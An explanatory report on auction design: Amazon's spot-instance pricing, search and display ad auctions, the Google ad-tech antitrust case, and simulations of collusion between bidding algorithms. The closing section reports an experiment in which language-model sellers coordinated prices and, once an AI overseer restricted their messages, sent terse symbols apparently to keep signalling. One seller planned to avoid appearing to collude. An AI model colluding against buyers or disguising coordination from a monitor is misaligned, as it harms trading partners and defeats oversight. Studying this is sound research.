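When A bids for one server, both bidders win and there is no losing bid, so the price falls to zero. As in the earlier example, a reserve price would remove A's incentive to bid for only one server. With a reserve price of $3, A would gain only $7 by doing so.

Amazon kept bids secret, so outsiders could not easily see whether anybody withdrew bids to lower the price. If the hidden-reserve hypothesis is right, this would usually have been pointless in the first half of 2010, because withdrawing a bid does not lower the price when the reserve sets it.

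### The end of bidding

On 28 November 2017, Amazon stopped using bids to set the spot price. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) promised "low, predictable prices". Customers could now request a spot machine without naming a price. InfoQ (2018) reported that the on-demand price became the new limit, which protects customers from anything like the $999.99 spike. Chelupati and Pary wrote in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, a post on Amazon's blog, that prices moved over days and weeks and that customers typically saved 70–90%.

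Prices became smoother but rose on average. Wolski and colleagues compared the 90 days before the change with the 90 days after it for 862 combinations of machine type and zone in North America. The average increase ranged from 37% to 61% by region. Some very large increases pulled up these averages, and the median increase was between 3% and 30%. Many machines became cheaper. Excluding the most extreme cases, prices for general-purpose machines fell by about 5% on average, while prices in the category that includes GPUs rose by 64%. Prices in that category then fell by about 7% over the following months.

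The comparison has no control group, so other changes in supply or demand may explain part of the increase. Wolski and colleagues also removed some high prices from the earlier period, which they took to be hidden reserve prices. Removing them is reasonable if no customer could have rented at those prices, but it makes the old market look cheaper.

For some customers, unpredictable interruptions were a bigger problem than higher prices. Wolski's team had used past prices to calculate how much to bid for a 99% chance of keeping a machine for a day. A group of American universities planned to rent extra capacity this way on a fixed research budget. After the change, Amazon used an undisclosed method to choose which machines to take back, and a higher bid no longer reliably protected customers from interruptions. Wolski told DCD that the result was no longer a market but "dynamically changing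 retail pricing".

Fox had a similar complaint. Under the old rules, customers could tell from a rising price that machines were running short. After the change, the price barely moved during a shortage, and AutoScalr could not tell whose machines Amazon would take, so it spread its customers' work over more types of machine. Fox still considered spot machines a good deal.

AWS still sells spot capacity this way in 2026. Its two-minute warning may leave enough time to save work, but probably not to move it without a gap, because preparing a new virtual machine takes about three minutes, according to *A Framework for Allocating Server Time to Spot and On-demand Services* (Wu, De Pellegrini and colleagues, 2018).

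According to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*, Google and Microsoft's Azure never auctioned spare servers. Rackspace, a smaller cloud company, brought bidding back in 2024. Its *True Auction vs Provider-Controlled Spot Pricing* describes a uniform-price auction in which a customer loses its machine when the market price rises above its bid. Rackspace says this is more transparent than Amazon's system, but it is advertising its own product.

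### When a spot market pays

Cheap spot machines can cost a cloud company money if they attract customers who would otherwise have paid the on-demand price. Economists call this cannibalisation. Lee, Vu and Jang (2023), in *Economics of Spot Instance Service*, model it by having each customer choose the service whose value to them most exceeds its price.

Suppose 100 customers value an hour of reliable computing at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $1. At an on-demand price of 50 cents, 50 of them buy and the provider earns $25. Now the provider adds a spot service at 20 cents, which is worth 60% as much to each customer because it can be interrupted. A customer who values reliable computing at 70 cents gains 20 cents from on-demand and 42 − 20 = 22 cents from spot, so it switches. In total, 25 customers switch to spot and about 17 new customers buy it. The provider now earns $12.50 from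 on-demand and about $8.30 from spot, about $4 less than before.

Abhishek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more general model, where jobs differ in their value and in how much a delay costs the customer. On-demand jobs start immediately at a fixed price. In the spot market, customers bid for priority, and their jobs may have to stop and resume later. Customers choose the spot market for jobs that can wait and on-demand for urgent ones.

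Abhishek and colleagues group jobs into classes by what they are worth. They prove that the provider would earn more without a spot market if, at its best on-demand price, every class still includes some on-demand buyers. In that case, every spot customer would have paid the full price rather than go without. They also generated 100 random cases with two classes of job, and fixed pricing alone earned more in all of them.

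They then constructed an example to favour the spot market, with valuable jobs that were costly to delay and less valuable jobs that could wait. If the valuable jobs were worth 10, the spot market raised revenue only when the others were worth between about 3.1 and 3.8. At 3.5, revenue rose from 25.0 to 26.6. A menu of fixed prices, with deliberate delays for customers who paid less, could have raised revenue above 33.

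These results assume that delay is the only harm an interruption does to a customer. In practice, somebody may also have to rewrite a program so that it can stop and resume. If this is harder for the most valuable jobs, their owners will stay with on-demand and the spot market will bring in mostly new customers. In the 100-customer example, if none of the original 50 switched, the provider would earn just over $28 instead of about $21. Abhishek and colleagues suggest that Amazon might also have had aims other than revenue, such as attracting small customers or learning which jobs it could interrupt in an emergency.

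Dierks and Seuken (2022) defend the spot market in *Cloud Pricing: The Spot Market Strikes Back*. They start from the fact that a provider must always keep many idle machines available, for maintenance or for customers with long-term contracts. According to Seuken's (2021) summary of their result, a provider that keeps its fixed-price service can typically increase its profit by also selling the idle machines on a spot market, and can do so while making some users better off and none worse off.

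The two papers disagree less than the subtitle implies. Both treat cannibalisation as a serious concern, and both describe only what "typically" happens. Abhishek and colleagues compare revenue, while Dierks and Seuken compare profit and focus on machines that the provider has to keep anyway. Other estimates are much more favourable to spot markets. In the most favourable simulation by Wu and colleagues, adding a spot market raised revenue by 461.5%. Outsiders can't tell which model fits Amazon without knowing how many machines stand idle and how many spot customers would otherwise pay full price.

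### What an automated buyer can rely on

A program buying compute on Amazon's spot market would often have been wrong to treat a low price as a sign of plentiful machines or a rising price as a sign of competition. In the first half of 2010, most price movements probably carried little information about demand, and since 2017 a steady price has not meant that a machine is safe from interruption. An AI agent would probably learn more by recording how often it loses each type of machine and how long it takes to get a replacement.

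Old data can also mislead an agent because the seller can change the rules. Amazon appears to have changed its pricing in January 2010 and again in October 2011, and it ended bidding in 2017. Several companies then found that their bidding software no longer worked. The service kept its name, and existing programs could order machines with the same commands, so an agent could easily have kept using a strategy that no longer made sense.

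The 2017 rules probably make it harder for an agent to accumulate machines by outbidding others. Under the old rules, an agent with a large budget could set a very high maximum bid and keep its machines while other customers lost theirs. A high maximum now seems to offer little protection, and a single buyer can no longer immediately lower the price by withdrawing bids. But customers have to trust Amazon's undisclosed method, much as advertisers had to trust exchanges that used hidden reserve prices. Rackspace's auction has a clearer rule for interruptions, but it could again let buyers protect their machines with high bids and lower the price through demand reduction.

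## Search advertising auctions and automated bidding

Amazon stopped auctioning spare servers in 2017, but search engines still auction the advertising slots beside their results. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) reports that American spending on search advertising passed $50 billion in 2017. Many advertisers leave the bidding to an agency or a program, so online advertising already offers evidence about software that spends other people's money.

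### Two slots and three advertisers

A search page usually has several advertising slots, and the higher ones get more clicks. In a generalised second-price auction (GSP), each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next one, and so on. Each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. When Decarolis and colleagues wrote, Google, Microsoft's Bing and Yahoo all used this format.

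Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007), who did some of the first research on GSP, give an example with two slots and three advertisers. The top slot gets 200 clicks and the lower one 100. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. If all three bid these values, the first pays 200 × $4 = $800 and the second pays 100 × $2 = $200. The third gets no slot and pays nothing.

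The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), which Facebook adopted, puts the advertisers in the same order but charges each one for the loss it causes the others. Without the first advertiser, the second would move up from 100 clicks to 200, a gain of 100 × $4 = $400. The third would get 100 clicks instead of none, a gain of 100 × $2 = $200. The first advertiser therefore pays $600. The second keeps the third out of the lower slot, so it pays $200.

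GSP seems to earn the seller $200 more, but only if advertisers bid what a click is worth to them. VCG is a truthful mechanism and GSP is not, although with a single slot both are ordinary second-price auctions. Suppose the lower slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100. The first advertiser can bid $10 and take the top slot, or bid $3 and take the lower one:

| First advertiser's bid | Gain under GSP | Gain under VCG |
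|---|---|---|
| $10 (top slot) | 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 | $2,000 − $402 = $1,598 |
| $3 (lower slot) | 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 | $1,990 − $398 = $1,592 |

Under GSP, bidding honestly gets the advertiser one extra click but lowers its profit by $392. Under VCG, bidding honestly is better, because the advertiser pays only $4 more for that click.

Edelman and colleagues concentrate on one stable outcome of GSP. In it, each advertiser below the top slot bids the amount at which it would gain equally from keeping its slot and from moving up one place and paying its own bid:

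bid = value − (clicks in own slot ÷ clicks in the slot above) × (value − next bid down)

If the top slot gets 200 clicks and the second gets 100, the second advertiser bids $4 − ½ × ($4 − $2) = $3. The first then pays 200 × $3 = $600, as under VCG, and the second still pays $200. Payments under GSP and VCG always match in this outcome. But GSP has many other stable outcomes, and an advertiser needs to know a lot about its rivals to find this one.

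Search companies originally charged each advertiser its own bid, which worked worse because bids tended to cycle. In the example, the first two advertisers would outbid each other a cent at a time, starting just above $2. At about $3, the second would do better to give up the top slot and take the lower one for $2.01. The first would then cut its bid to $2.02, enough to stay on top, and the second would start outbidding it again. Decarolis and colleagues note that people often cite such cycles as the main reason the industry moved to GSP in the early 2000s.

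### Bidding to a budget or a target

An automated bidder is software that sets bids for an advertiser who states only a budget or a target return. It estimates what each view or click is worth, for instance by multiplying the chance of a sale by the profit from one. It then has to solve this problem:

maximise Σ *vx*, subject to Σ *px* ≤ *B* and Σ *vx* ≥ *T* × Σ *px*

*v* is the value of one advertising view and *p* is its price. The variable *x* is 1 if the software buys the view and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ means the sum over all views. *B* is the budget, and *T* is the average value the advertiser requires per dollar spent.

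The software should start with the views that offer the most value per dollar and continue until it reaches one of the limits. This means buying every view whose price is below some fixed multiple of its value. If views sell in separate second-price auctions, the software can do this by bidding *m* × *v* for each view, where *v* is the view's value and *m* is the same for all views. It then wins exactly those views whose price, the highest rival bid, is below *m* × *v*. If the advertiser sets both a budget and a target, the software uses the smaller of the two multipliers they allow. This solution is nearly optimal when each view is a small part of the total. In practice the software doesn't know the prices in advance, so it has to adjust *m* as it spends.

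Suppose four views are worth $8, $6, $4 and $2 to an advertiser, and the best rival bids are $2, $3, $5 and $4. Different instructions lead to quite different purchases:

| Instruction | Multiplier | Views bought | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1 | First two | $14 | $5 | $9 |
| Maximise value, spending at most $10 | 1.5 | First three | $18 | $10 | $8 |
| Maximise value, getting at least $1.40 per dollar | 2.1 | All four | $20 | $14 | $6 |

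With the return target, the software pays $5 for a view worth $4 and $4 for one worth $2. The advertiser still gets about $1.43 per dollar overall because the first two views were bargains. The target limits only the average return, so the software can use the profit on good purchases to pay for bad ones. An advertiser that wants to grow may accept this. An AI agent told to acquire as much compute as possible at a minimum average return would have the same reason to use its surplus to buy compute for more than it is worth.

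A bidder that maximised its percentage return would buy only the first view, making a $6 profit on $2 of spending. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reports that, with such bidders, sellers lose the most revenue under first-price rules when few bidders compete, and lose less as more join.

Using a single multiplier depends on the auction being truthful. In a first-price auction, a multiplier of 1.5 would make the advertiser pay $12 for the first view, when just over $2 would have been enough. To avoid overpaying, the software would have to estimate the highest rival bid for each view. GSP causes a similar problem because bidding the same multiple of value everywhere can leave an advertiser in the wrong slot, as the 199-click example shows.

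Some advertisers want more control than setting a budget and a target gives them. In October 2026, Google introduced optional settings that let advertisers rank channels by priority and divide a budget among them, according to Digiday's *Can flipping the ad auction wrest control of ad tech from Google?* The settings apply to search, shopping and two other types of campaign.

### When every advertiser uses one

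Automated bidders can follow their instructions perfectly and still send advertisements to the wrong places. For example, two advertisers might bid for two ad views, A and B. The first values A at $10 and B at $1, while the second values A at $0 and B at $10. Both tell their software to maximise value without losing money overall.

The first advertiser's software can use a multiplier of 11, so it bids $110 for A and $11 for B. The second bids $10 for B. The first wins A for nothing, because nobody else wants it, and pays $10 for B. It has spent $10 on views worth $11 to it, which its instructions allow. To win B, the second would have to pay $11, more than the $10 it is worth to that advertiser. The two views produce $11 of value instead of the possible $20.

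Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved that the loss cannot be much larger than this. When automated bidders in truthful auctions have settled on their best multipliers, the advertisers together get at least half the value that the best possible allocation would give them. The argument is short if each view sells in its own second-price auction and every advertiser only has to break even:

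1. No bidder needs a multiplier below 1, because buying a view for less than it is worth always helps the advertiser break even.
2. If a view goes to the wrong advertiser, the right one must have bid at least its full value. The winner therefore paid at least that much.
3. Winners' total payments cannot exceed the total value they received.

The right advertisers therefore missed out on no more value than the total the winners received. The views that did go to the right advertisers are also worth no more than that total, so the best possible total is at most twice the actual one.

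The seller can improve this guarantee by setting reserve prices if it knows roughly what views are worth. With a reserve of $5 on A, the first advertiser would have to pay $15 for both views, which are worth $11 to it, so its software would have to give up B. If every reserve is at least half of what the view is worth to the advertiser who values it most, the guarantee rises from one half to two thirds by the same argument. These are worst cases, and ordinary auctions may lose much less.

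### One agency bidding for rivals

Advertisers who compete for the same search term may hire the same marketing agency. Decarolis and colleagues trace the growth of this practice to at least 2011. In the United States, seven agency networks placed bids through central trading desks. A shared agency can coordinate its clients' bids and lower what they pay, even if no client asks it to collude.

Their main example has four slots, with 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and five advertisers who value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. Without an agency, the seller earns $96 under either GSP or VCG. Now suppose one agency bids for the $5 and $3 advertisers. Under GSP, the bids that set prices change as follows:

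| Advertiser's value per click | Bid without the agency | Bid with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (independent) | $3.15 | $2.90 |
| $3 (agency client) | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| $2 (independent) | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $1 (independent) | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The agency bids for its $3 client as if a click were worth only $2 to that client. This saves the independent $4 advertiser 50 cents on each of its 10 clicks, or $5. The $4 advertiser then lowers its own bid by 25 cents, because its current slot is now cheaper, which makes moving up less attractive. The agency's $5 client pays that bid for each of its 20 clicks, so it also saves $5. The seller's revenue falls by $10 to $86, and half of that loss comes from the independent advertiser's lower payments.

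Under VCG, the seller also receives $86, but the independents' bids don't change because honest bidding is still their best strategy. A low bid directly reduces the payments of everyone above it, so, other things being equal, an agency does more damage with clients low in the ranking than with clients at the top. It also does more damage when its clients are next to each other in the ranking.

The two formats lose the same amount only if the GSP agency hides what it is doing. In the example, its bids look exactly like ordinary competition among advertisers with slightly lower values. A search engine that sees bids but not values would have no way to tell the difference. An agency that doesn't care about detection can do more under GSP. If it represents the $5 and $4 advertisers instead, the same formulas give these results:

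| Format and agency's approach | $4 client's bid | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | just over $3.00 | $86 |
| GSP, imitating competition | $2.65 | $86 |
| GSP, undisguised | just over $2.30 | $79 |

The $4 client still gets its slot for $2.30, because the next bid down hasn't changed, while the $5 client pays much less. GSP can also put advertisers in the wrong order. In another example, with eight advertisers, the agency lowers one client's bid so far that an independent advertiser that values a click at $10.30 takes a lower slot than an agency client that values it at $10.20. In the model, VCG always keeps the right order. This result surprised the researchers, because economists generally regard VCG as highly vulnerable to collusion.

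Competition among agencies may not solve the problem. An agency with several clients in one auction partly sets the prices they pay, much as a bidder does in a first-price auction. With some combinations of clients, two such agencies never settle on stable bids, and the old bidding cycles could return.

These theoretical results assume that everyone knows what a click is worth to everyone else. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that agency bidding could help explain the steady fall in advertising prices before 2020, but their model doesn't measure how much of the fall agencies caused.

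### Many principals using one AI model

If many principals use one AI model to buy advertising or compute, they might have the same effect as clients of a shared agency. This is an inference from the agency model, which does not include AI, and it depends on how the principals use the AI. A bidding service that knows all its customers' values and maximises their combined profit does what an agency does, and could lower a GSP seller's revenue from $96 to $86 in the same way.

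If each principal runs a separate copy of the same model, and each copy knows only its own budget and maximises only its own profit, no copy has a reason to lower a bid for another's benefit. The copies may still make similar guesses about prices, and some learning algorithms reach low prices without any shared agency. An investigator would therefore want to know whether the copies share information and whose profit they maximise, as well as which model they use.

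An agency's clients can also leave and bid for themselves. In one VCG example, an agency represents three advertisers and could raise their combined profit from $650 to $655 by moving one of them down a slot. That client would then earn $145, but it could earn $150 by bidding alone, so the agency has to keep it in its original slot. This protects clients only if they know roughly what they would earn alone, which a principal that has always used an AI service for its bidding may not know.

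Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a US appeals court revived claims over software that sellers share to set prices, with emphasis on allegations about non-public data and common price recommendations. An AI bidding service that pooled its customers' private values would raise similar concerns on the buying side.

### Google on both sides of the auction

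Bidders can also lose because the auctioneer favours itself. The US Justice Department and 17 states accused Google of doing this in display advertising, where it supplies software to both buyers and sellers of advertising space. Website owners manage their space with Google's ad server, DFP, and sell it through Google's exchange, AdX. Many advertisers bid through Google Ads, formerly AdWords.

The case concerned three policies in particular:

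- "First Look" gave AdX buyers a chance to take a view before other exchanges could compete for it. If the preset minimum was $1 and an AdX buyer offered $1.50, the website could miss a buyer elsewhere who would have paid $3.
- "Last Look" let AdX compete after the best outside bid was in. Websites had begun to use header bidding, which collects bids from several exchanges before the ad server makes its final choice. If the best of these was $3, an AdX buyer willing to pay $5 could win for just over $3, while its rival had to bid without seeing any AdX offer.
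- "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. They could not use a higher minimum to offset Google's advantages or to favour a cheaper exchange.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), an opinion article critical of the outcome, says these policies manipulated the auctions in Google's favour. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, ad servers for websites and exchanges for display advertising. She rejected a further claim about the networks through which advertisers buy ads. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the core violation was that Google tied its ad server, DFP, and its exchange, AdX, together. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts Google's share of the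 ad server market at 91%.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that picks the winning advertisement, and possibly to sell the rest of DFP later. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused all three requests because the plaintiffs had not shown the strong causal link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly that the law requires before a court breaks up a company. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* reports that she also wrote that "lack of trust alone" could not justify a sale. The European Commission, however, considers that only a sale of part of Google's services would remedy the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

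Brinkema instead ordered Google to change how it runs the auctions. She banned the three policies in the auctions her opinion covers and barred Google from requiring websites to use one product to get the other. AdX must also accept requests from rival ad servers and from Prebid, the open-source software that runs much header bidding. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending Unified Pricing Rules alone would reduce AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6% of each sale.

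Other remedies make the auction easier to check. For each advertisement, Google must give websites a file with the competing prices, any adjustments to them and the reason the winner won. Websites will also be able to get AdX's bid data, including losing bids. These records go to the websites as sellers, so an AI agent buying the advertising would not necessarily see them. Buyers would depend more on the court's monitor, who would have access to Google's source code. They would also depend more on a rule, described by Legal 500, that bars AdWords from favouring Google's own advertising tools when it bids.

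On 2 October 2026, the two sides filed a single draft judgment with their rival wordings side by side in brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reported that they disagreed about deadlines, access to data, the monitor's powers and how soon the changes would reach other countries. The judgment is to take effect 60 days after the judge enters it and last six years, although the government had asked for fifteen. In mid-November, Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over* reported that the parties were still working on the final judgment and that Google intended to appeal against the 2025 ruling.

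Prebid has proposed reversing the order of the auction. At present, Prebid's winning bid enters Google's ad server and then competes against AdX. Under the proposal, ad servers would submit their bids to Prebid, so the final comparison would happen outside Google's software. AdExchanger's *Prebid’s Proposed Auction Overhaul Would Do What The Court Wouldn’t* notes that Prebid cannot force Google to connect in this way.

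None of these remedies applies to search advertising, which the draft judgment excludes. A separate case may test how fairly a company runs such auctions. At the start of September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had "secretly inflated prices" in auctions for advertisements beside its search results. Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* reports that Amazon strongly disagrees with the claims.

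## Experiments on collusion between bidding algorithms

A shared agency can lower its clients' payments because one program sets several bids at once. Separate programs may also end up bidding low without communicating. Outsiders can rarely tell from a live auction whether bids are lower than they would be under competition, because they don't know what the item is worth to each bidder. Researchers therefore mostly use simulations, in which they choose those values and can calculate what competitive bidders would pay.

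### A price of 0.24 instead of 0.95

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), two programs bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. They could bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. Competitive bidders would both bid 0.95 under either first-price or second-price rules, because a rival could profitably outbid anything lower.

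Both programs used Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much profit each possible bid will bring, now and in later rounds, and updates the estimate each time it makes that bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one in case it works better.

Across 1,000 repetitions, the second-price auctions settled at a price of 0.95. The first-price auctions settled at widely varying prices that averaged 0.24, so the seller earned about three quarters less than in the second-price auctions.

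These programs kept no record of past rounds, so they could not have punished a rival for an earlier high bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low prices to what happens after a chance high bid. Suppose both programs bid 0.20, so each wins half the time and makes 0.40 per round on average. Then one happens to bid more and starts winning every round. Under second-price rules it pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so nothing brings its bid back down. Under first-price rules it pays its own bid, so it learns that 0.25 is the cheapest way to win.

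The other program now loses every round and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.25. The two programs then share the wins at that price, and each earns only 0.375 per round. Their estimates for 0.25 fall, while those for 0.20 still reflect the earlier, more profitable rounds. Both programs eventually return to 0.20, and the cycle can start again.

Further simulations support this explanation. When the researchers started both programs at 0.40 and made them experiment more, second-price bids climbed back to 0.95 but first-price bids stayed low. When the researchers pushed the programs towards lower bids, second-price bids also fell below the competitive level. They also tried rules under which the winner pays a mixture of the two bids. These auctions are not truthful, but the programs still bid competitively when the price depended almost entirely on the losing bid, so the lack of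 truthfulness can't be the main reason for the low prices.

Most of the problem disappeared from the first-price auction, and bids rose to about 0.90, when the seller announced the lowest bid that would have won. A program can use this information to calculate what every possible bid would have earned and correct all its estimates at once. In the example, the estimate for 0.20 now falls as soon as the rival bids 0.25, because a bid of 0.20 would have lost. Google began giving buyers the same information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first-price rules. The information helps only if the buyers' software uses it to correct its estimates for all possible bids.

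More competition prevented low prices less reliably. A third Q-learning program made low prices harder to sustain, but those prices returned when the researchers set the programs to put even more weight on future profit. Adding a bidder that bid at random pushed most of the programs' bids up to 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have been more profitable for them. A reserve price of 0.20 mainly eliminated the lowest prices.

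### The same auction with different software

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reproduces the low first-price bids and shows that they easily disappear when the programs' settings change. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs start by estimating that every bid will earn more than any bid could, so they try all of them early on. When the programs started with estimates of zero and kept experimenting at a constant rate, they settled on competitive bids. Prices also rose when the programs put much less weight on future profit.

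Low bids also depended on the two programs being alike, and bids rose when their settings differed. A Q-learning program learned to bid competitively against one using Exp3, a method that gradually shifts towards the bids that have earned the most, though this took longer. Two copies of another common method, UCB1, also produced low bids, but bids rose when UCB1 faced Exp3. In a few other pairings with Q-learning, bids stayed below the competitive level.

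In a more realistic test, three bidders drew new random values every round. After ten million rounds, programs using Exp3 were bidding almost exactly as theory predicts competing bidders would.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that when bidders used basic Q-learning programs, the auction format made almost no difference to revenue, and the number of bidders mattered much more. Second-price auctions earned more with two learning methods that take account of information about the current auction, while first-price auctions earned more with software that paces its spending. A seller therefore can't tell which format will earn more without knowing what software its customers use.

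In these tests, low bids appeared most readily between identical programs with identical settings. This is a concern if many buyers bid through separate copies of one AI model. Variety among bidders seems to protect the seller from these low bids.

### When cheating pays

Economists usually explain lasting collusion by punishment. Bidders keep their bids low because they expect a price war if anyone bids high. Whether this works depends on how much they care about later rounds:

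weight on the future ≥ (gain from cheating − gain from colluding) ÷ (gain from cheating − gain from competing)

The weight, δ, is what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth to the bidder today. It is close to 1 for a patient bidder that expects to meet the same rivals again, and 0 for one that is buying only once.

Suppose a bidder gains 8 by cheating for one round, 5 per round by colluding and 2 per round by competing. Colluding forever is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 8 now and 2 in every later round, or 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

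5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 5 ≥ 8 − 6δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The formula also gives (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 2) = 0.5.

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, two bidders that both bid 0.05 would make an average of 0.475 each per round. If one cheated by bidding 0.10, it would make 0.90 in that round, and if they competed, each would make 0.025. The threshold is therefore 0.425 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.49. Under second-price rules it is about 0.51, because the cheater pays only 0.05 and gains slightly more.

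Each extra bidder reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but barely changes the gain from cheating. The same calculation for larger first-price auctions gives these thresholds:

| Bidders | Minimum weight on the future |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Bidders with some memory could also take turns winning, which works especially well under second-price rules. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05, so the winner pays 0.05 and a cheater would have to pay 0.95. The threshold from Banchio and Skrzypacz's formula is only about 0.03 here, compared with 0.63 for taking turns under first-price rules.

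Theory therefore suggests that second-price auctions are at least as vulnerable to collusion as first-price auctions, but the results for the simple programs showed the opposite. The programs put a weight of 0.99 on the future, far above every threshold for two bidders, but they had no memory, so they could not punish each other or take turns. Their low bids are collusion only in the loose sense that prices stayed below the competitive level.

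### What the platform lets bidders see

Programs with memory behave differently. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated a search advertising auction with two slots, one that gets five clicks and one that gets two. The three advertisers value a click at $3, $2 and $1. Under the generalised second-price rules described earlier, competitive bidding would earn the seller $10 per round.

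The researchers compared two data policies. In one, each Q-learning program sees all the bids from the previous round, remembers them and can calculate what its other possible bids would have earned. In the other, it sees only its own reward. They also tried some versions in between:

| What the programs know and use | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|
| Only their own reward | $8.76 |
| All previous bids, but no weight on future profit | $8.57 |
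| Their own reward and the price they last paid | $7.79 |
| All previous bids, with memory and weight on future profit | $7.20 |

Hiding the bids raised revenue by 22%, from $7.20 to $8.76, still below $10. Most of the difference came from the $2 advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top slot. It bid $1.51 on average when it couldn't see its rivals' bids and $1.20 when it could.

The price the $2 advertiser pays depends on the $1 advertiser's bid, and the $2 advertiser bids low to keep that price down. The $1 advertiser wins nothing, so its profit is the same whether it bids 20 cents or $1. When the researchers forced the $2 advertiser to raise its bid from $1.20 to $1.60, the $1 advertiser raised its own bid, which raised the $2 advertiser's price. All three advertisers returned to their usual bids within two to five rounds. This looks much like punishment, and it depended on the algorithms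 having memory and giving weight to the future. When either was removed, revenue rose almost to the level it reached when the platform hid the bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that more information made bidding competitive, while Decarolis and colleagues found that it lowered bids. Memory probably explains much of the difference. A program that uses rivals' bids only to correct its estimates learns to outbid them, but one that also remembers the bids can learn how its rivals react. Banchio and Skrzypacz warned that revealing bids might backfire if bidders switched to programs with memory.

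Platforms therefore have a financial reason to withhold data. Yahoo used to show advertisers all the bids, while Google keeps them private. Since September 2020, Google's report on search terms has left out terms that few people use, and Google gives privacy as the reason. Decarolis and colleagues do not dispute this reason, but their simulations suggest that hiding rivals' bids also raises the platform's revenue. Revenue rose by 38% under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rules, and by 82% in another example where the top slot got nearly all the clicks.

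A related working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024), used neural networks as well as Q-learning, with up to five bidders. It found that better-informed programs put the advertisers in the right order more often but paid the seller less. An advertiser earned more when it alone had better information. A platform that also supplies bidding software may be the better-informed party. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, by Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues, finds that platforms can use superior information to raise their revenue significantly.

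### Language models as traders

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no information about markets, language models are trained on text that includes accounts of cartels and price wars, and they can send each other messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices for competing sellers kept prices well above the competitive level. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, reported prices 30–40% above that level and noted that subtle changes to the instructions affected the models' strategies.

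Agrawal and colleagues ran a test in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. In the main version, sellers could send one another a message each round. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without.

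They tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both since replaced with several newer generations. The results below are for GPT-4.1 sellers:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
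| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Their written reasoning also showed more signs of coordination when scored by a second language model. But the evidence that buyers paid more is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two average trade prices overlap ($88.06 to $92.87 with messages and $86.18 to $89.69 without).

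The sellers with messages did not earn more in total, as members of a successful cartel would have. They asked for higher prices and made an average profit of about $10.50 per lot, compared with $7.70 for sellers without messages, but the totals imply that they made roughly 43 trades per session instead of 79.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. This choice is a convention, because with five buyers and five sellers each trading one lot per round, any price between $80 and $100 would match supply with demand. A price of $91 may therefore show only that the sellers bargained harder.

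The overseer was another language model that read the sellers' messages. The sellers' instructions warned that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer found serious collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single "~" or "↓", apparently to suggest holding or lowering prices. One GPT-4.1 seller planned to learn what the others thought "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Prices fell, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the shorter messages.

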